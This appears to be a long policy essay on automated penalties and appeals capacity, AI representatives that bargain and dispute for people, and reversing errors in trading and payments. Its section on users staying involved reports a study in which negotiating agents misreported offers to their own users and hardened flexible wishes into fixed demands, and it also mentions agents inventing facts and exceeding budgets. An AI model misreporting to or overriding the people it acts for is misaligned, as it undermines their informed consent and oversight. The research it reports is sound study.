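Suppose the agency receives 200 challenges a day, each takes 30 minutes to review, and each reviewer has six hours a day for casework. That is 100 hours of work, which 17 reviewers can just manage. If the number of challenges doubles to 400 and each takes 45 minutes because it is longer, the work triples to 300 hours and the agency needs 50 reviewers.

| | Challenges a day | Minutes each | Hours of work | Reviewers needed |
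|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 30 | 100 | 17 |
| Twice as many | 400 | 30 | 200 | 34 |
| Twice as many and longer | 400 | 45 | 300 | 50 |

If it keeps 17, it has 102 hours of review time a day. It can give every challenge about 15 minutes, a third of what each needs, or it can review 136 a day for the full 45 minutes and leave 264 to wait. At that rate, the queue holds 5,280 cases after 20 working days. Someone who joins it then will wait about 39 working days, nearly eight weeks; the tenant in the first section lost her flat on day 40.

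Managers will usually prefer spending less time on each case to letting a queue build, because nobody outside can see the shorter reviews. The office still meets its deadlines, but its decisions get worse. A queue, by contrast, shows up in the statistics. For example, the Legal Ombudsman aimed to finish 80% of its simplest cases within 325 days and managed 27.8%, according to Today's Family Lawyer. An agency that publishes its average minutes per case along with its waiting times makes both problems visible.

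Seventeen reviewers were also too few to begin with, because an office needs spare capacity to recover from ordinary absences. If one of the 17 is ill, the other 16 can complete only 192 of the day's 200 challenges. When everyone is present, they can clear only four of the leftover cases a day.

Naito argues that hiring can't keep up for long if the load grows by a steady percentage each year. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers would be enough for 2.6 years. At the 37% that the Legal Ombudsman saw in its latest year, it would be enough for 2.2 years, and halving that growth rate would extend this to about four. The mathematics is simple and correct, but Naito's parameters are assumptions, and he developed the argument for places like patent offices, where anyone may submit as much as they like. Appeals are limited by the number of decisions. If the agency issues 8,000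 penalties a day, it can't receive more than 8,000 first challenges a day, though people can still submit longer challenges and repeat them.

An agency partly controls its own review workload, because each penalty it issues may be challenged. Software lets it issue ten times as many penalties for little extra money. The budget for reviewers should therefore rise with the number of decisions, so that the savings from automation pay for the extra hearings.

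A regulator could enforce this by charging each institution for the challenges against it. Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman fee reforms risk widening the justice gap* (2026) raises an objection to the Ombudsman's fee plans that also applies here. It warns that charging a firm simply because a complaint progresses weakens the link between fees and fault, and may push firms to settle for commercial reasons. Charging the institution only when it loses would keep that link, but would raise less money and give the institution another reason to fight challenges.

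### Filters, and the people they keep out

Institutions that can't hire enough reviewers look for ways to reduce the work. The crudest is to refuse AI-written challenges, which British guidance generally rules out. The National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* stresses that a complaint written with AI is still a complaint. AI-detection software is unreliable, and Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026) warns that it may treat multilingual, disabled or neurodivergent people unfairly. They are also among the people AI helps most. In Rose's account of the Ombudsman's survey, three-quarters of those who used AI said it helped them understand the process and feel more able to complain.

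Some ombudsmen are already introducing complaint forms and length limits, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. Many long complaints lack a clear request, and a form can ask which fact is wrong, what evidence shows it and what the person wants done. If a form cut the average case from 45 minutes to 35, the agency would need 39 reviewers instead of 50. But a strict length limit is hardest on people who write without AI, because a chatbot can shorten ten pages to one in seconds. Rose reports that only 16% of over-55s who complained or thought about it had used AI, against 70% of under-35s. A strict limit also hurts anyone with a complicated case. Wrigleys Solicitors' *How Can Academy Trusts Proactively Prepare For And Respond To The Use* (2026) recommends keeping phone calls and meetings available, and notes that the health service and parliamentary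 ombudsman now publishes suggested prompts for people who draft complaints with AI. A one-page form with room for attachments, which staff can fill in over the phone, would exclude far fewer people.

English courts charge fees of £35 for claims of up to £300, rising to £10,000 for the largest claims, with exemptions for some people. The National Law Review calls this an effective filter, but it filters by the size of the claim more than by merit. Someone with a 60% chance of recovering £50 can expect £30, so a non-refundable £35 fee makes the challenge pointless. Someone with only a 20% chance of winning £300 can expect £60, so she will still pay the same fee. Refunding the fee to winners raises the first person's expected gain to £16 but doesn't deter the second.

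From 2013, Britain charged workers up to £1,200 to take a case to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017, in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor*. It noted that the share of successful claims had not risen, even though a rise would be expected if the fees had mainly discouraged bad cases. A person whose benefit has just stopped may be unable to pay even a refundable fee.

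Naito suggests instead that a verified person who exceeds a set allowance of submissions should have to wait before each extra one enters the queue. A rich submitter could avoid this only by finding more people to wait. The delay may suit a patent applicant, whose filing date is safe in the meantime, but it would be bad for a tenant, because it lengthens challenge time while her rent goes unpaid.

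**Random audits.** The agency could properly examine a random 136 of the day's 400 challenges and leave the rest unreviewed. The other 264 people would then miss out on a remedy by chance. This becomes much fairer if the agency applies the results to everyone in the same position. If reviewers found that most of the sampled people with fortnightly pay had been wrongly penalised, the agency could cancel all such penalties, including those of people who never objected. Some people who did underreport their income would escape a penalty, and people with unusual cases would gain nothing, since no group result fits them.

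UA.News reports that some councils are considering AI summaries, and TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that others already use AI to summarise information and draft replies. If summaries brought the average review back to 30 minutes, 34 reviewers would be enough. But if summaries left out the decisive fact in 3% of cases, 12 people a day would be affected, and the experiments on deference suggest that a busy reviewer would rarely check the original for it. People whose strongest point is an unusual detail deep in a long submission would be most at risk. The agency could send each person the summary to correct before the reviewer sees it. This would need a short, fixed deadline, and silence should not count as agreement, because some people won't be able to check the summary in time.

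Priority lanes let reviewers first take the cases in which the damage will soon become permanent. If 60 of the 400 challenges come from people about to lose their home or their only income, all 60 get a full review that day, which takes 45 hours. The remaining 57 hours cover 76 of the other 340. No one is formally excluded, but the least urgent cases may never be reviewed, so the agency should reserve some hours for the oldest. Since people can use a chatbot to make any complaint sound desperate, priority should depend on facts that staff can check quickly, such as a stopped payment or a landlord's notice. People in informal housing have no such notice, so they will need to be able to explain their situation to someone.

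| Response | What it saves | Whom it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Forms and length limits | Reading time | People without AI or help; people with complicated cases |
| Fees | Number of challenges | Poor people; anyone with a small loss |
| Random audits | Most individual reviews | People not drawn; unusual cases |
| AI summaries | Reading time | People whose best point the summary omits |
| Priority lanes | Nothing, but reduces permanent harm | People with lesser losses or hardship they can't document |

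If the agency wanted to exclude as few people as possible, it would start with the form, the phone line and the priority lane, and add summaries once it had tested them with planted cases. Software could also grant the clearest challenges. Suppose it granted 100 of the 400 daily challenges, reviewers checked ten of those, and the form and summaries together cut each review to 30 minutes. The agency would still need 26 reviewers. With only 17, it would have to issue fewer penalties. If people challenge 5% of penalties, 400 challenges a day come from 8,000 penalties. Seventeen reviewers who spend the full 45 minutes on each case can handle the challenges from 2,720 penalties a day, so the agency could limit its software to that number until it has hired more staff. Some people who really owe money would repay it later, but that delay harms the agency far less than a wrongful penalty harms the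 person who receives it.

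## Giving people AI representatives

Most of the safeguards so far make institutions wait for people. An AI representative would instead help a person respond faster. It could watch for decisions around the clock, collect evidence and object within minutes, following goals and limits the person had set in advance.

For the tenant who lost the flat on day 40, a representative that already had the payslips could cut the 20 days of preparation to almost nothing, but the answer would still arrive on day 42. If the agency also notified the representative electronically on day 0, the answer would come on day 30, in time to save the flat. But a representative can't speed up the review, and many of them together might slow it down. If representatives objected to every penalty, the appeals office in the earlier example would receive 8,000 challenges a day instead of 400.

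### The case for representatives

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines AI agents as people's "faithful representatives". In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier works out what such agents might do. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately. Usually it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose one rule on everybody.

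Krier thinks AI agents could remove most of that cost. In one of his examples, a parent's agent takes account of a child's asthma and charges diesel lorries a fee to use the street. A lorry's agent works out whether to pay or go another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the fee. Agents could also organise people who have little power alone. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would give each person an equal vote, whatever their wealth. He would keep the state to enforce agreements, protect basic rights and prevent catastrophic harm.

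Easier bargaining doesn't stop people from holding out for more. Krier proposes that homeowners facing a developer privately enter the least they would accept, and that software combine their figures into one offer. He argues that exaggerating gains them nothing, because everyone receives the same price and too high a figure could make the deal fail, but an owner can sometimes gain by it. Suppose the developer would pay ten owners up to £300,000 in total. Nine would accept £10,000 each, and the tenth would accept no less than £20,000. If all ten must agree to the same price, each gets £20,000. If the tenth claims to need £30,000, the deal still goes through and she gains another £10,000. This is risky because she has to guess the developer's limit, and Krier would also charge people who repeatedly name extreme prices.

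Representatives might also weaken large online platforms' power over their users. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent could compare prices across sites, challenge unfair charges and help its user switch to a competitor. Agents could also discover that many users have the same grievance and coordinate their complaints, or help them all leave.

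A platform can prevent this by blocking the agents. Many platforms' terms of service forbid automated access, and a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity suggests that courts may require an agent to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. A delivery platform could then close a worker's account and also block the agent that would have contested the closure. Pattison and colleagues propose that people who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. Platforms would have to disclose which agents they block, and could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms such as fraud. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill with similar aims, the AI AGENT Act, on 29 June 2026.

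Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Their concern about cost is reasonable and could justify a limit on traffic, but a single objection to a closed account puts almost no load on a platform's servers.

### What happens when agents are unequal

The evidence on AI representatives comes mostly from bargaining experiments. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and property. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, trading with itself. Compared with that baseline, weaker models received 7% to 14% less when they sold to DeepSeek-R1 and paid 1% to 2% more when they bought from it, which would be an extra £2,500 to £5,000 on a £250,000 home.

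Weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget about 12% of the time. Agents with generous budgets tended to bargain less hard, and some revealed their budget and then paid more than the list price. A claimant who tells her representative the lowest offer she would accept runs a similar risk.

These models are now old, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found inequality between newer ones. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each to trade their belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted, and their agents then bargained without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The employees then carried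 out the 186 deals from one of the all-Opus versions, worth just over $4,000 in total.

For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That sample is too small to rule out that a fair number noticed, and the participants were volunteers at Anthropic, which makes both models. Still, people are unlikely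 to challenge a bad deal that looks fair to them.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, looked for more serious mistakes. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a supplier agreed on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. They divided nine models into three tiers by capability and instructed the agents to reject loss-making contracts. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, one side still accepted such a contract in 19.2% of cases in the weakest tier, 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Most of the failures came from two older models that did not reason through a problem before answering. A cheap model that could do so failed in 2.9% of cases. Simple software could catch many of these errors by checking each contract for a loss before anyone signed.

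A model's ability predicted less reliably which side got the better deal. Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one got a larger share of the joint gain whether it bought or sold. But Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's top model, got only 27% when it sold to other companies' top models.

The agents' patience mattered more. Each agent's instructions stated how much value both sides would lose through delay. Liang and Xu's main design left most of the variation in shares unexplained, but these figures accounted for 90% of the variation it could explain. Buyers got about 71% of the gain when the supplier was much less patient, and 40% when the buyer was. A tenant about to lose a home is the impatient side, while an agency can wait for months. The tenant could tell a representative to bargain as if there were no hurry, but would still lose the home if the agency held out. A hold would help more than a cleverer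 agent, because the tenant could wait without losing the home.

### When the person stays involved

People could keep more control by staying in touch with their agents during a negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games, using eight models. In half the runs, the agent received a fixed description of its user's preferences. In the other half, it could consult the user, played by another language model, and needed the user's consent to a deal.

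Agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average. Consulting the user only at the start gave about half that gain, and a user who just replied "I'll leave it to you" gave none. The gain came mainly from simple contests over money. In two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently, an active user made no clear difference.

The agents also misled their own users. In about 13% of runs with an active user, the agent misreported the negotiation, for example by giving the wrong figure for the other side's offer, or left out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents presented flexible wishes as fixed demands in 17% of runs, compared with 3% without a user. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. None of this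 behaviour reliably earned more money.

Real people might respond differently, and Pan and colleagues used a language model to identify most of the bad behaviour. But the results suggest that a person's consent means little if they have seen only the agent's summary. The screen where someone approves a settlement should show the other side's actual offer, copied from the record by separate software.

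### How people treat someone represented by AI

A representative may also get worse treatment because it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play three-player games. In each round, any two or all three players could agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although every player was human, and players couldn't see their own labels.

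In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned about 18% less. Other players left them out of somewhat more agreements, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. The gap was nearly as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human (£0.148 a round) as when they described it as independent (£0.160).

Officials who review appeals aren't competing with claimants for money, so they may not show the same bias. The players were also an online sample from the United States. But the study complicates the proposal that agents should always identify themselves. An institution needs to know that a representative has its user's authority, since otherwise anyone could settle a stranger's case. The reviewer doesn't need to know who or what drafted the challenge, so one office could check the authority and pass on only the claim and evidence.

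### Why a dispute is different from a bargain

In the games, each side usually wants a deal and a higher payout counts as success, but in a dispute one side may be right. Suppose Michigan had demanded $4,000 from Martin, the worker whom its software wrongly accused of fraud, and her agent had bargained the state down to $1,200. If an experiment measured success by the share of the demand saved, her agent would score 70%, although she owed nothing. An agent trained to reach agreements might be especially likely to make the mistake of settling such a claim.

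Disputes also depend on evidence and on how a reviewer judges it. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could find a missing payslip, recognise that an agency had applied the wrong rule, or tell its user when the agency was right. Liang and Xu gave both sides nothing if talks failed, but an agency that has already stopped a benefit keeps the money while talks continue, so it loses much less than the tenant if they fail.

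Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a trial, partly inspired by Krier's essay, in which agents help people at an event propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. This trial is closer to ordinary life but doesn't involve an institution that has taken someone's money. A more useful trial would randomly assign real claimants to an AI representative, a human adviser or the usual help, and have independent experts judge how many received the correct decision.

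### Whose challenge it is

Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent needs no rights of its own, because it exercises its user's. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. Their argument depends on the agent staying within the authority it was given. The law already sets such limits for human agents, along with duties of loyalty, care and obedience. Since software can't pay damages, the company that supplies it would have to bear those duties.

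A person's standing is still hers if the agent mostly keeps her options open and she decides when to give one up. That suggests limits like these for a benefits dispute:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Watch for decisions, request the file, collect evidence | The agent |
| File a short objection or ask for a hold | The agent, which then tells the person |
| Assert new facts or send private records | The person confirms first |
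| Accept a settlement or drop a challenge | The person confirms first and can withdraw for three days |
| Admit fraud or give up all future appeals | Only the person |

The agent can object without asking its user because an unwanted objection is easy to withdraw, while a missed deadline may be hard to undo. The user needs to confirm new facts because agents invent things. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. A similar invention in an appeal could make an honest claimant look like a liar. Another agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which a quick question would have prevented.

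Confirmation only works if the other side waits for it. A settlement offer that expires in ten seconds forces the person to let the agent decide or lose the offer, so institutions should keep offers open for several days. Nobody could confirm each concession in high-frequency negotiation, where agents might make thousands of small bargains. A limit of £5 per bargain wouldn't help much, since 3,000 concessions of 2p each cost £60. The agent should also have a monthly limit on its total concessions and stop when it reaches that limit.

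**Withdrawing a concession.** Courts often hold people to deals made by their human agents if the other side reasonably believed the agent had authority. It is less clear how far this applies to software agents. Allowing people to withdraw from a deal for a short period would protect those who confirmed it in a hurry or whose agent misled them. But they could also accept an offer just to see how far the agency would go, then withdraw and demand more. To prevent this, a withdrawal should return both sides to where they were. If the agency had offered to reduce a £2,000 penalty to £800, its offer would lapse, neither side could use it as evidence, and the appeal over the full £2,000 would resume. Withdrawal can't restore something like a hotel room that someone else has since booked, so an agent needs tighter limits when it bargains over such things.

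**Divided loyalty.** One company might supply both the tenant's representative and the software that the agency or landlord uses. That company could let the tenant's lowest acceptable offer reach the other side, or quietly discourage claims against a large customer. Krier expects competition to solve most such problems, because users will abandon agents that serve them badly. Project Deal gives a reason to doubt this, because people who struggle to notice that their agent is weaker than someone else's will probably also miss slight disloyalty. Krier considers the hardest part of his proposal to be designing an agent that is loyal to its user and showing that it is.

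His framework also lets the provider's terms limit what the user can tell an agent to do, so a provider could forbid challenges to itself or its customers. Platforms might also block outside agents and offer only their own. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents, makes the related point that outcomes depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. A worker contesting a closed account should never have to rely on an agent supplied by the platform that closed it.

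**People who refuse.** Krier's ideal agent would know its user's health, habits and finances, and some people will reasonably not want that. His road example shows how they could lose out. If every street but one charges lorries a fee, the lorries will use the street whose residents have no agents. The law would need to give those residents a default fee, such as the average on nearby streets, so that having no agent doesn't count as agreeing to everything. Shorter deadlines could also hurt people without agents. If nine in ten claimants had agents that replied within an hour, an agency might cut the time for objections from 30 days to two. Most people would notice no change, but anyone who needed 20 days to prepare would lose the right to appeal.

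### Reducing the inequality between agents

Krier proposes that governments or charities provide a basic agent to people who can't afford one, much as courts provide public defenders. Alternatively, people could receive vouchers to spend on an agent of their choice, with more support for legal and civic matters than for parking disputes. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero.

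But your bargaining position gets worse when someone else buys a better agent, whereas your phone works just as well when someone else buys a better phone. Haiku 4.5 was a recent and capable model, and its users still got worse prices when others had Opus. A basic service would help more with appeals than with bargaining, because a reviewer who sees the right payslip should reach the same answer whichever agent found it. It would also prevent the worst errors, if Liang and Xu's results for the middle tier carry over to other tasks. An agency should not run the agent that challenges its own decisions, so vouchers or an independent public body would be safer.

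Matching agents of similar ability would address the relative advantage directly, but it is difficult. Qwen3-Max ranked among the top models and still did badly against other top models. Even giving both sides the same model doesn't ensure an even result. The buyer got 91% of the gain when Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, and 38% when GPT-5.2 did.

A neutral operator could instead have two agents negotiate the same dispute twice, swapping sides, and average the results. When GPT-5.2 negotiated against the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 52.3% with GPT-5.2 and 35.2% with GPT-5-mini. Averaging would give the buyer about 44%, whichever agent it started with. This cancels the difference between the agents but not a shared tendency to favour sellers. Both sides would also have to trust the operator with their private information. This method might suit small disputes over money on a shopping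 site, but it would be a bad way to decide whether someone committed fraud.

Duties of loyalty cost less than either remedy, but they wouldn't make a weak agent stronger. They would require a provider to keep the two sides' information apart, refuse payment from the other side and disclose any conflict of interest. Since users may not notice a breach, a regulator would need the power to inspect negotiation records and run test cases.

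A human channel protects people whom better agents can't help, including those who refuse to use one. It needs the same powers and deadlines as the automated route, because a phone line that can only take messages would put its users at a disadvantage. Suppose 10% of people want half an hour of staff help at the appeals office that receives 400 challenges a day. That is 20 hours of work a day, or four more employees at six hours each. Hiring them is much easier for an agency than repairing the harm to 40 people a day who have no other way to object.

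The human channel and the duties of loyalty should therefore be in place before any institution may treat an agent's acceptance as its user's. A basic service should follow wherever most people on the other side already have agents. Until then, an institution that uses AI to negotiate with unrepresented people could at least have its software make one fair offer and explain it, without haggling.

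## Reversing decisions and compensating people afterwards

Some wrong decisions will take effect despite every safeguard, and somebody then has to reverse them or pay for the damage. Many operators would rather let their software run at full speed and correct its mistakes later.

### The case for repairing errors later

Suppose an insurer's software settles 100,000 travel claims a year within seconds and underpays 1,000 customers by an average of £200. Correcting every mistake would cost £200,000. Having an employee check each claim first, at £8 a claim, would cost £800,000 and delay payment to all 100,000 customers, including the 99% whom the software would have paid correctly. A customer who gets the missing £200 a month later, with interest, has lost very little.

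An insurer that has to pay for its mistakes also has a reason to prevent them. It knows its own software better than a regulator does, so it can judge which improvements are worth the money.

That incentive depends on how many of the mistakes the insurer pays for. If only 100 of the 1,000 customers notice and complain, it pays out £20,000. An improvement costing £50,000 that halved the errors would then save it £10,000 a year. If it had to repay all 1,000 customers, the same improvement would save £100,000 a year.

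### Cancelling mistaken trades

Stock exchanges have long reversed some decisions that machines made in a fraction of a second. Under IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule*, for example, the exchange can cancel a trade that contains an obvious mistake, such as the wrong price or number of shares.

Only a member of the exchange, usually a broker, can ask for a review, and it must do so in writing within 30 minutes of the trade. An exchange official compares the trade's price with the last price before it. Outside regular trading hours, the two prices must differ by at least 20% for shares worth up to $25, 10% for those worth up to $50, and 6% for more expensive ones. The official generally decides within 30 minutes of the request. A member who disagrees has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel made up of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a deputy, and representatives of two other members. If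 the panel upholds the decision, the member who appealed pays $500. Either side can still take the dispute to arbitration.

For example, a saver asks her broker at 8:40 am, before regular trading begins, to sell 500 shares for at least $43 each. The last trade was at $40. The broker's software enters $34 by mistake, and a firm buys all 500 at that price. She receives $3,000 less than she would have at the last price. Since $34 is 15% below $40, the trade exceeds the 10% threshold, and the official should normally cancel it if the broker asks in writing by 9:10. She then gets her shares back and the buyer gets its $17,000 back. If the firm had paid $36.50, the difference would have been under 9%, and she would probably have had to accept a $1,750 loss.

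She can't file the request herself. If she first checks her account at 10 am, she is too late, although her broker may have noticed the mistake. If the price was more than three times the threshold away from the reference price, which here means below $28, the official may accept a late request, but only up to an hour after the trade.

If she made the same mistake at 11 am, the price bands described earlier would stop a large company's shares from trading more than 5% below their recent average, so she could sell for no less than about $38. Her loss would be at most about $1,000, but she generally couldn't have the trade reviewed, because American exchanges ended most reviews of trades made during regular hours in 2022. In a filing in the Federal Register (2022), the exchange NYSE Arca argued that the bands could be considered better protection because they prevent bad trades.

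The exchanges kept a few exceptions because a band can be wrong. In one of NYSE Arca's examples, a company replaces every ten shares with one, so a share that closed at $5 should now trade at about $50. If trading opens at $5 anyway, the software correctly calculates a band around the wrong price. Sellers would lose 90% of their shares' value on trades inside the band, so an official can judge those trades against the $50 price instead and cancel them.

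### The trades cancelled in 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened before the bands existed, and exchanges had to decide what to do about thousands of trades at absurd prices. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, told Congress that as the markets closed, officials from the exchanges agreed on a common standard, under which they would cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3 pm at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40.

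The usual cut-off for cancelling mistaken trades in one or a few shares was 10% to 20%, according to CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, about 70% of which were exchange-traded funds. The shares in those trades were worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 prices.

Someone who had sold 100 shares worth $50 each for $20 got the shares back. Someone who had sold them for $21 was only 58% below the earlier price and lost $2,900. The regulators' figures for exchange-traded funds show how many people were in the second position:

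| Fall from the 2:40 price | Trades in exchange-traded funds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 13,607 | Stood |
| 20% to 50% | 6,906 | Stood |
| 50% to 60% | 1,148 | Stood |
| More than 60% | 11,080 | Cancelled |

A 20% cut-off would have cancelled about 8,000 more trades in these funds alone. The sellers in those trades received roughly $30 million to $48 million less than they would have at 2:40 prices, and the buyers benefited. Trades in ordinary companies' shares also stood. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, notes that almost 500,000 Procter & Gamble shares traded in the minute when the price reached its low, down 36%.

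Many people sold that afternoon only because they had placed *stop-loss orders*, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level but don't guarantee that price. Financial Advisor's *Herds and Bubbles* points out that some of them may have been on holiday while computers traded for them. Themis Trading's notes on a later speech by Schapiro record that the crash triggered $2 billion of such orders and that losses could have been about $200 million. That would be an average loss of 10%, so most of these sales would have fallen far short of the cut-off. A Marketplace (2011) interviewer told Schapiro that some listeners had also received huge tax bills because of the forced sales.

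A lower cut-off would have hurt people on the other side of the trades. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares at $18 during the crash and resold them a minute later at $45. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the resale, the firm has sold shares it doesn't own. Once the price is back at $50, it has to buy replacements and loses $5,000 instead of making $27,000. Firms that fear this will stop buying just when sellers need them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that trading firms considered possible cancellations, among other things, when deciding whether to keep trading that afternoon.

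Firms could at least plan around a cut-off they knew in advance. In September 2010 the SEC approved a trial of common rules that left exchanges less discretion. Under IEX's current version, the cut-off for errors affecting 20 or more securities is 30%, if such trades can be reviewed at all. Members can't appeal rulings that several exchanges make together, because so many other trades depend on those rulings. Making rulings final quickly protects the market as a whole, but it leaves someone whose trade falls just inside the cut-off with no appeal to the exchange.

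### Card disputes and refunds for fraud

Card payments are easier to reverse because the money comes back from a known shop. In a *chargeback*, a customer disputes a payment with the bank that issued the card. That bank uses the card network to reclaim the money from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the claim with evidence, such as proof of delivery.

American law limits what customers lose when someone uses their card or account without permission, typically to $50 for credit cards and as much as $500 for debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Customers have to notify the bank properly to get this protection.

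Those limits don't help people whom criminals trick into authorising a payment, but Britain's refund rule covers them. When it began in October 2024, banks generally had to refund victims within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, unless the victim had been grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks each paid half, so the receiving bank also had a reason to look for accounts that criminals were using.

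### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

The Green Sheet's *Why agentic commerce is creating a new category of dispute* describes a case that fits neither system well. A customer doesn't want a purchase that an AI agent made, but nobody stole the card, the shop may have done nothing wrong, and the agent may have stayed within its instructions.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that American law is largely settled on disputes between the customer and the bank. If a customer gives an agent the details of a debit card or bank account, the law presumes that she authorised its payments, even those beyond what she intended. A credit card payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which is a broad test. A credit card customer can still dispute charges for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but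 the seller usually bears the loss.

The law on debit payments may be less settled than Goodwin suggests. Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* points out that a customer loses her protection when she gives access to another "person" who exceeds their authority, and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person. If it doesn't, she could argue that she is still protected. The bank could reply that the agent is only a tool, so she made the payment herself.

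The dispute between the customer and the company that supplies the agent is less settled. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting all its user's conditions, but the flight has a one-hour connection in which she must clear customs and check her bags in again. She never mentioned connections, and no list of instructions could cover everything, but she could reasonably argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. American courts would have to decide such cases one by one, based on what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

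Payment companies are writing their own rules in the meantime. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, verify users' instructions, enforce the limits users set and keep records. Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions and add no new dispute procedure, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026*. Chargeflow sells services to shops that fight chargebacks, so it has an interest in stressing this gap. American Express, by contrast, has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. How much this helps will depend on what American Express counts as erroneous. PayPal says it looks at whether the customer authorised a payment and received the item, and not at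 the AI's intent or behaviour, but this doesn't settle what the customer authorised.

Regulators haven't answered the question either. In the June speech discussed earlier, Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability for mistaken purchases among the biggest issues that agent payments raise for regulation and industry standards. The British Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt. Chargeflow reports that the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, dated 11 November 2026, would let consumers set how freely agents may buy for them.

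A workable rule could separate three situations. Suppose a user tells her agent to book a flight for under $400:

| What the agent books | Why she objects | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| A $450 flight | It broke an explicit limit | The agent's provider |
| A $380 flight with an impossible connection | No reasonable traveller would want it | The agent's provider |
| A usable $380 flight | She would have preferred another airline | The user, apart from any ordinary right to cancel |

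The provider should have to prove what she asked for, because it keeps the record. In the first two situations, it should also pay her back immediately and settle with the airline afterwards. A chargeback would usually take the money from the airline, which sold the ticket the agent ordered and can't improve the agent. Goodwin warns that some customers will disguise regret as a dispute, and the third row is meant to exclude them. Some cases would still be hard, such as a three-hour connection in the middle of the night.

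Small purchases would need quicker treatment. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* reports a Consumer Bankers Association warning that widespread mistakes by agents could overwhelm the system for handling disputes. If one faulty update makes 50,000 agents buy the same item twice, the provider should refund all the duplicates together.

### Losses that repayment can't undo

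A duplicate purchase is easy to reverse because the shop can take the item back. The tenant who lost a flat can't simply get it back, because the household that has since moved in did nothing wrong and would become homeless. The firm that resold its shares during the flash crash was in a similar position, though it lost only money.

One mistake can also lead to several other harmful decisions. If a benefits agency wrongly stops a tenant's benefit, the tenant's bank may refuse the rent payment and charge a fee. The landlord then reports the arrears, a credit agency lowers the tenant's score, and a lender refuses a loan for a deposit on another flat. Paying the missing benefit doesn't correct these later decisions, because they were based on accurate information: the rent really was late. The benefits agency should also write to each organisation to say that its mistake caused the arrears,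 and the credit agency should have to remove them from the tenant's record.

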